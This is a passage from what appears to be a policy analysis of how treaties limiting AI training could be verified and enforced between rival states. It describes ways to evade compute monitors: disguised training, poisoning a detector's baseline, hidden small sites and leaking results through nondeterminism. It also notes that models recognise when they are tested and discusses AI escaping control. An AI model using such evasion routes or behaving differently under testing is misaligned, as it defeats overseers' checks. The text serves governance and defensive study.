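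A ban on research should slow the erosion. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes a gain of 50% a year under a treaty like MIRI's, which would stretch the 18 months to about four years. The 50% figure is a guess about how well a ban would work.

How long a fixed compute limit stays safe depends on its initial margin. If training a dangerous model would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP with the methods of the first year, a limit of 10²⁴ starts with a thousandfold margin. That margin would last a little over six years if training efficiency tripled every year, and 17 years if it rose by 50% a year. Nobody can say how long a real limit would last, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model is unknown.

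### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest plan for checking compliance. The researchers interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers. The plan covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand of the chips above would do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so the plan suits a limit somewhat looser than MIRI's.

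Security features inside the chip block unapproved software from starting and keep a protected log of what the chip runs. Inspectors compare this log with the owner's declaration. This method could give the clearest view of a known chip, with the least room for error. It fails if someone has tampered with the chip, and owners might have to replace older chips that lack good security.

**Network taps** are devices that intercept data on the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so a tap could show that a cluster supposedly answering customers' questions is really training a model. Owners could add taps to existing data centres. But nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else, and both sides would have to trust the device.

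Inspectors could look for hidden work by comparing a data centre's power use with the computing jobs its owner declares. They would rerun a sample of those jobs on a separate, secure cluster to check that the jobs are real and measure how much computing they need. If the power use implies more computing than the declared jobs need in total, the owner may be hiding work. Owners could try to defeat this check with code written to look more demanding than it is, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such code among the unsolved problems.

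**Whistleblowers.** An employee can reveal a hidden site, a false declaration or banned research, and this requires no new technology. A good precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing is least likely where a project has a small, loyal staff or where the state punishes informants' families.

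Inspectors can interview researchers and officials and look for inconsistencies. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. But well-prepared liars can get through an interview, and lie detectors are too unreliable to determine who is lying.

**National intelligence.** Spies, intercepted messages and financial records can expose a project without its government's consent. But a state that believes it has found a project may be unable to show others its evidence, and it may be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after their intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

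Several layers of verification help a great deal if they fail independently. If each of six layers has a 30% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 0.07% of the time. A hidden site, however, has no taps or meters installed, and older chips keep no log that inspectors can read. That leaves whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which would all miss the site 2.7% of the time. If its staff are so few and loyal that each method misses the site 80% of the time, all three would miss it about half the time.

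### What inspectors could use now

Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research and engineering. They were still fairly hopeful, because inspectors with enough access can often check compliance without new technology. For example, they can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the same case more confidently. It proposes placing inspectors alongside employees at AI companies and data centres, with AI agents helping them read company records. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is reasonable for a big company's main site, but an undeclared site would have no inspectors.

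Scher and Thiergart add several mechanisms to the six layers. In one, servers around the world could verify a chip's rough location by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

One proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across several groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the owner's code.

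A more ambitious idea is a guarantee processor, a secure device attached to the AI chip. It could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The device would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed such designs among ideas without a working prototype.

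| Mechanism | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Usable now, if states grant access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now |
| Power readings for a whole site | Usable now to find large loads, but not to identify AI training |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Current sensors on individual chips | Researchers have tested them on single chips |
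| Network taps | Designs and some components exist |
| Guarantee processors | No working prototype |
| Secure data centres that rival states both trust | Years of work |
| Compute meters built into chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more to spread |

If work on built-in meters began now, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari points out that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. These mechanisms are practical to introduce because chip-making is concentrated in a few companies, but he warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop them.

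### What tests in 2026 found

The most useful experiments measured the electric current that a chip draws. Chips have built-in current sensors, but the owner controls the software that reports their readings and could replay old ones. An inspector's own probe avoids that problem.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. A program that learned from these recordings could distinguish between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief change in power draw at each step, when the chip updates the model's weights.

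The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways. They tested each disguise against a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but it caught the fourth, which scatters small updates through ordinary use, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that flagged the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheater who used them would need more chips or time.

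Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and reports anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training that he had hidden in declared work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The detector's weak point is the recording of declared work it learns from. An owner who secretly trains a model during that recording makes the detector ignore training. Kimpson set the alarm level using 340 five-second samples. Adding 18 samples of training made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing extra false alarms. Inspectors who tested the detector with ordinary training would not have discovered the problem, because the detector still caught ordinary training. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recordings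 and test the detector with training that closely resembles declared work.

Both experiments used a single chip. At Kimpson's false alarm rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them, since a large training run should set off alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has tested this. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson and two co-authors looked for the regular rhythm of training in the power use of a whole data centre, but the readings were simulated.

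Measuring how much hidden work a chip has done is harder than recognising what kind of work it is. The energy a calculation uses depends on the numbers, their format and the chip's settings, all of which the owner controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the maximum amount of hidden computing that a power reading could fail to rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, this maximum was 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format. The maximum fell to 5.9% under the strongest extra conditions, which included the right to run the declared work again.

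If the 5.9% figure also held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the owner could hide up to 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. Power meters are therefore useful only alongside other checks, which is how Baker and colleagues intended them to be used.

### Training spread over many sites

Until recently, frontier training needed one big building because the chips had to exchange data quickly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately and combine their results from time to time. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a well-funded developer could use such methods to exceed several existing or proposed training limits using clusters too small to require registration. Training this way is less efficient and more expensive, but still feasible. He recommends tracking chips, examining financial records, encouraging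 whistleblowers, and basing registration requirements on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

Electricity records offer another way to find small sites. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. That load would be obvious in a house, and it would also stand out in a small business, because most shops and offices use far less power at night. Utilities already search for such patterns. In British Columbia, some 4,000 cannabis farms were using stolen electricity at the peak, and Parshall estimates that each used about as much as a 16-chip site. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the readings on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

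A site inside a larger business is harder to find. Parshall estimates that 235,000 places in the United States use enough power to hide 16 chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 sites of that size to finish within two years. Inspectors would need to visit fewer than 3,000 of the 235,000 places a year, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 sites in that time. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

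Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. For 10²⁵ FLOP, Parshall's figure rises to about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 if small sites can be hidden in very large businesses. For MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, the chips in the worked example would need only three sites. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit 63% of all 235,000 places, at a rate of about 74,000 a year. At that scale, a tip from someone such as an electrician would help inspectors more than thousands of random visits.

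Parshall's calculation also assumes that inspectors can trust the power company. That is reasonable when a government is looking for private violators in its own country. But a government that is itself cheating can alter the records or build its own power plant, so other states would need independent meters and the right to visit sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such visits, called challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested one.

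### Better models without a new training run

A developer can improve a finished model through post-training, which takes much less computing than the original training. MIRI's draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, or about 2,900 chip-days, which 100 chips could do in a month. In one common kind, the model generates many answers and is trained on the successful ones. Most of the computation is the same as in ordinary use, with occasional updates to the model's weights. This pattern resembles the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, so the kind of training that needs the fewest chips may also be the hardest to recognise with power sensors.

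Developers can also get better results by giving a model more computing power while it runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. This involves no training, so a limit on training doesn't restrict it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests several ways to monitor models while they run. Automated filters could scan users' requests and the model's answers, and report signs of banned research. AI companies already use similar filters against other misuse. Chips could also block any model that is not on an approved list. But users can disguise their requests, and earlier locks of this kind on films and software have a poor record.

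Outside testers could also look for sudden improvements in a model whose developer has declared no new training, which would suggest undeclared training. These tests are imperfect because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a developer could avoid the tests by keeping its best model secret.

Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. Security and regulation support each other here, because inspectors can monitor every copy of a model only if nobody has stolen one. This approach comes too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, fits on 16 H100s, so people could run it on a cluster that MIRI's draft would not require them to register.

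### Research that needs few chips

Checking that research has stopped is harder still. Scher cites his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations had needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight of the chips in the worked example would do that much computing in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

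A secret laboratory would still face several obstacles. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. At most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field. Once the work is a crime, many of them will stop and investors will leave. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

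He lists 28 ways to look for what remains, including search warrants, sting operations, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and AI programs that check companies' code. Together they would be extremely intrusive, and he warns that a government could use them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem more useful and less dangerous.

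One of his ideas is to require anyone who wants to train on a large, monitored cluster to submit the code, which inspectors would check for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. Inspectors wouldn't have to find a secret laboratory. The laboratory could still make discoveries, but it couldn't use them on the world's biggest clusters without revealing them.

Verification gets harder as AI takes over research. Inspectors can learn about a secret project from whistleblowers, interviews with staff and payroll records. Once AI can do most of the work, such a project needs hidden chips but very few people, so these sources lose much of their value. AI companies are already automating parts of the research, so an agreement that depends on informants would have been easier to verify a few years ago than it is now.

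### Hardware that neither side trusts

American companies design most advanced AI chips. If a chip reported its own activity to inspectors, China could suspect that the designer had built in a way to spy on it, and the United States could suspect that a Chinese owner had altered the chip to send false reports. Examining the chip may not show whether either suspicion is correct. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Unlike faulty software, a chip altered at the factory can't be repaired with an update.

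Ansari thinks treaty designers should settle for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it. This could be enough, and perfectly tamper-proof hardware may be impossible. Nuclear inspectors already use a similar method when they put seals on containers and doors, knowing that a state can break a seal but probably can't do so without leaving a trace. The method works if a broken seal has consequences and if inspectors return before the owner has finished a forbidden training run, which means within a month for 1,000 chips.

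Another answer is to use equipment that each side can check for itself, so neither has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose such a design, which also addresses the conflict between inspection and secrecy.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Inspections would let outsiders into sites that strong security is meant to keep them out of. The draft standard for SL5 sites calls for windowless rooms, vetted staff and escorts for almost everyone. MIRI's draft agreement would put American and Chinese inspectors into the data centres where monitored training takes place. A developer that followed both would be protecting its work from Chinese intelligence while letting officials chosen by China into its data centres. The worry that inspectors might spy has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq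 to spy on the Iraqi military.

Nuclear arms control has long had the same problem. An inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation could reveal how it is built. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape, but this couldn't prove that the object under a cover was a warhead.

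Weapons laboratories developed the information barrier to let inspectors check a warhead without learning its secret design. A detector and a computer inside a shielded box measure an object's radiation and show only a green or a red light. Some boxes check agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. Others compare the object's radiation with a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real.

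Both sides then have to trust the box. The warhead's owner fears that it secretly stores the full measurement, while the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show green every time. They can build it together, as Britain and Norway did in exercises that began in 2007. They can also make several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. Information barriers have worked in exercises, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that a state dismantled a warhead.

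A template is reliable only if it was made from a genuine warhead. Kimpson compares this to his own detector, whose recording of declared work is a kind of template that the owner could falsify.

Cankaya and colleagues' proposal is an information barrier for a whole data centre. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. Nobody can work out the data from a good hash, but changing even one letter produces a different hash. The system would work as follows:

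1. A device at the entrance to the data centre's network copies everything that goes in or out and calculates hashes of it.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching data to a sealed facility.
4. Computers there repeat the work and report whether it matches what the owner declared.

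Because the inspectors already hold the hashes, the owner can't rewrite the record. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false one. A simple piece of glass splits the light in the optical cable and gives each side its own copy, so the owner can make sure that the inspectors get only hashes. Where the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can use them to hide a message.

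The design covers only what passes through the network connection, so someone has to make sure that there is no hidden radio or second cable. It also needs a sealed facility that both sides trust, which doesn't exist yet. Rerunning an AI calculation doesn't always give exactly the same answer, and an owner could use the small differences to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 million bits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making AI calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have made progress on it.

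Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Governments could test it together before they negotiate a treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping arms control to progress. A similar test for AI could use a data centre that runs only open-weight models, so that there would be no secret weights to steal.

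For model weights, the conflict between security and inspection looks manageable. A site with one guarded network connection is harder to steal from and easier to monitor. The slow network links that Scher and Thiergart propose would hinder both theft and illegal training runs.

The conflict is much worse for algorithmic insights. To enforce a research ban, someone has to read the code and decide whether a method is new, which a hash can't show. An inspector who reads it may remember the idea. Scher suggests that an AI could review the code and report only violations, like the light on the warhead box. Both sides would have to trust the reviewer, and its makers would have to ensure that developers couldn't trick it. Until such a reviewer exists, a state under a research ban must either let foreign inspectors see some of its most valuable ideas or accept that its rivals won't be sure it is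 complying.

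## Would rival states accept limits and keep to them?

Inspectors can only report violations, so whether a treaty lasts depends on whether the governments that signed it would rather keep it than break it. Their preference depends mostly on how they value AGI and what they expect their rivals to do. A simple two-player game shows how much inspection or trust an agreement would need.

### Restraint and racing as a game

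Suppose two states each choose between restraint (keeping to a limit on AGI development) and racing. The numbers are illustrative values of each outcome to the choosing state.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 point each, though both would have got 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back doesn't help on its own, because each state would still do better by breaking it.

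Inspection does help. Suppose the rival detects cheating with probability d, early enough to answer by racing too. A cheat then gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, which on average is

4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d

A state that keeps an agreement with an honest rival gets a payoff of 3, so complying is better than cheating once d, the probability that inspectors detect a violation, exceeds one third. Cheating would still be the worse choice if inspectors missed six violations in ten.

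That is encouraging, but it depends on the prize for racing alone. If the prize is T, a state does better by complying when d exceeds (T − 3)/(T − 1). For a prize of 10, the rival must detect 78% of cheating before it succeeds, and for a prize of 100, 98%. This is why Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to be decisive, thought a treaty fanciful.

A state also has to consider that its rival may be cheating. If it is honest and catches the rival, it can race and get 1, but if it misses the cheating it gets 0. If both cheat, both get 1. With the original prize of 4, honesty is the better choice in these cases:

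| Chance of detecting a cheat | Honesty pays if the chance that the rival cheats is below |
|---|---|
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 94% |

At 40%, an agreement could work in theory but would collapse at the first serious rumour, while at 90% it could survive much mistrust.

### When leaders fear losing control

People who think superintelligence may escape its builders would put a lower value on racing alone. Reduce it from 4 to 2 and leave the other payoffs as they were. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth

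2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is the better choice for a state when p, the probability that its rival also holds back, is above one half. This is an assurance game, like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma but with less favourable numbers. Neither state wants to cheat a partner it can trust, but a state that thinks its rival will probably race should race too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, though a small change in confidence can move the two states from one to the other.

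Even a moderate fear of losing control can make mutual restraint more attractive than racing alone. If sole control of a superintelligence is worth 4, mutual restraint is worth 3 and losing control is worth −6, then racing alone with a chance x of losing control is worth 4 − 10x. That drops below 3 once x is above 10%, and reaches 2 at 20%. But a loss of control in the rival's data centre would be just as bad for a state that had held back, so fear alone is a poor reason to stop unilaterally.

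Much of the argument about treaties is really an argument about which game the states are in.

| Belief about AGI | Who holds it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable, and decisive for whoever gets it first | Aschenbrenner, Arnold | Prisoner's dilemma with a huge prize; a treaty needs almost certain detection |
| Powerful, but a rival could catch up | Many who favour licensing could accept this | Prisoner's dilemma with a modest prize; fair detection is enough |
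| Quite likely to escape control | Katzke and Futerman take this possibility seriously | Assurance game; each side needs confidence in the other |
| Almost certain to escape control | Yudkowsky and Soares | Racing never pays; the task is to convince leaders of the danger |
| Useful to everyone, like electricity | Narayanan and Kapoor | Both sides gain by building, so neither should want a limit |

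The American and Chinese governments may hold different beliefs about AGI. If Chinese leaders feared losing control of it and American leaders wanted the advantage of building it first, the Americans would race unless they expected to be caught, and the Chinese would foresee this and race too. Each government therefore needs to know what the other believes. Speeches are weak evidence, because a leader who plans to race can also warn about the dangers of AI. Opening a data centre to inspectors is better evidence, because a government has to give something up to do it.

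### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the main alternative to a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want exactly the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites would easily spot it and China would respond. They think states should deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete hard in everything else.

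They call the deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Its premise is that one state's superintelligence would threaten all the others whether or not its builder could control it. A controlled one might destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. An uncontrolled one would endanger everybody. This premise is cleverer than Aschenbrenner's because it gives a rival reason to act whichever danger it believes in. Fearon's doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power apply only to the danger from a controlled superintelligence.

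The next premise is that a particular step is worth stopping. Hendrycks and colleagues call it an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think a state that ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

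Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative was losing to a rival. By comparison, when Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton before the first nuclear test in 1945 what risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, Compton said three in a million.

MAIM also requires AI projects to be easier to sabotage than to defend. A rival could secretly degrade a training run, attack a data centre's computers, or bomb the data centre itself. If every government knows this, none should dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

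In the game above, sabotage has the same effect as detection, but the relevant probability is the chance that a rival both notices the project and manages to stop it. If noticing and stopping each have a 60% chance, the combined chance is 36%, just above the one-third threshold. If the prize for winning alone is 10, each would need a chance of about 88%.

The nonproliferation part of the strategy is aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would keep track of advanced chips, partly with features that report a chip's location, and developers would protect model weights and screen customers. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but not if it helps attackers cause catastrophic harm. They would restrict AI for biology and for hacking infrastructure, because a cure for an engineered pathogen would lag behind its release, and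 water plants and power grids may go years without installing a software fix. Rival states could agree on this part of the strategy most easily, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains when AI helps terrorists make pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues' advice on competitiveness is meant to build national strength. They want countries to make their own AI chips in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts off supply, adopt AI in their armed forces, and make immigration easier for AI scientists. They also want laws for AI agents and measures to limit the political damage from automation. But the same chips and researchers would also help in a bid for superintelligence, so a state that follows this advice will look to other states rather like one that is breaking the rule against dominance.

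### Would the threat work?

A rival has to know when to carry out its threat. It can count data centres, but a recursion could begin inside one it has watched for years and would look much like thousands of AI agents writing ordinary software. In another 2025 essay, Arnold called this an observability problem. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which need constant adjustment and never get a final solution, and they ask for more transparency.

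Weapons-grade security weakens deterrence by sabotage, which makes limits between rival states harder to maintain. While American companies are at about SL3, Chinese intelligence has some chance of noticing a recursion and quietly disrupting it. If the companies reached SL5, Chinese intelligence would lose most of that chance, and China would be left with missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection for weights, but mainly against rogue actors. Companies could try to serve both aims with security that stops criminals but not the top intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner would strongly object to that compromise, because those agencies could also steal the model.

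Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a state can avert attacks on its AGI projects. It can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals with transparency and shared technology. The first two weaken MAIM because they make sabotage less likely to succeed or riskier to attempt. Reassurance supports MAIM, but exchanging transparency for safety is itself a limited agreement between rivals.

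Telling when a rival has crossed a red line is a bigger problem. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Even METR, with access that no foreign spy could count on, found it hard to say whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, or bomb a company that hasn't crossed the line if it acts on suspicion. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to win could start a war even if Fearon is right about what the technology can do.

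Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should define their thresholds and announce them beforehand. That would help, although rivals would also learn how far they can safely go. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics that deterrence was still the best available option. That is a fair reply to someone who proposes a treaty without enforcement, but it doesn't make the thresholds any clearer.

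Then there is the risk of war. Suppose that letting a rival win is worth 0, stopping it is worth 1, and war is worth −20. An attack that has a chance w of starting a war is worth

(1 − w) − 20w = 1 − 21w

An attack beats doing nothing only if the risk of war is below about 5%. An untraceable hack might meet that condition, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory almost certainly would not. If leaders expect defeat to mean subjugation, and value it at −10, they should attack even at a 52% risk of war. That belief makes their threat to attack credible, but it also makes war much more likely.

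Historical support for the threat is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued its programme. Sabotage has mostly caused delays, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The proposed remedies, such as remote sites and warnings agreed in advance, would reduce deaths from a strike but do little about the anger that follows.

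MAIM and MIRI's halt agreement both rely on force. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states will renege on treaties "without the threat of force", and Article XII of MIRI's agreement authorises force. But under MIRI's agreement, states would agree the limit first. That limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, has faults, but it is a far clearer red line than MAIM's, which is a "destabilising" project.

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same collection as Mueller, suggest a third course. They think AI is poorly suited to arms control, so they would not try to limit it. Instead, a cartel of leading states and companies would enforce standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. The standards could make later limits easier to verify, but they would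 do little about a civilian company that builds a superintelligence, by accident or on purpose.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they met again in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that week, from 23 to 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House then announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell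 the other.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both the dialogue and the channel in its bulletin *Urgent* (2026) and said the next round of talks would be in November. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese bulletin used "artificial intelligence" throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. It also reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

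The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks, but took almost nine more years to agree to the first limits on their arsenals. A hotline also helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

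Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their governments described the talks quite differently.

The American account comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in an interview that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He then gave a narrower version, in which a human must take part before either side launches a major military operation. Unlike the first version, this might not cover a drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

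The official Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump doesn't mention military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal rather than something Trump accepted. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says China's foreign ministry also recorded a call by Trump for cooperation on superintelligence, but no specific safety mechanism. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to set up such guardrails but doesn't specify them, and the official Chinese account doesn't mention them.

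In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments both announced that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go much further, but it is hard to hold a government to an agreement that only the other side has described.

The two governments also disagree about where rules should come from. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether talks with Washington were enough, China's foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. China may be sincere, but it gives up little by taking this position while the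 United States is certain to refuse. The position doesn't show whether China would accept a limit that froze the American lead.

American conduct fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance game. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, the United States will lose a way to slow it without its consent, and may have more reason to negotiate.

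A hotline makes sense in every version of the game, because even a state that races wants to avoid a war caused by misunderstanding. A government's agreement to one is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a limit on training. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

Other governments have gone further in their public statements. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, summarises the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the departing secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international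 scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents.

Aguirre welcomed this but asked countries for licensing, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He also wants countries to ban companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. The market ban is the measure the 22 could use without American or Chinese consent. Few of them have a frontier developer to restrain, but foreign developers have customers there. A ban wouldn't stop a company from training a model for its own government, though, and it would deprive businesses in the 22 countries of products they use.

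States have moved slowly even on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons. In September, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York urged states to start negotiating a legally binding agreement at a UN arms conference in Geneva. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, the conference agreed to begin drafting international rules. It works by consensus, so the states with the most to lose can delay an agreement.

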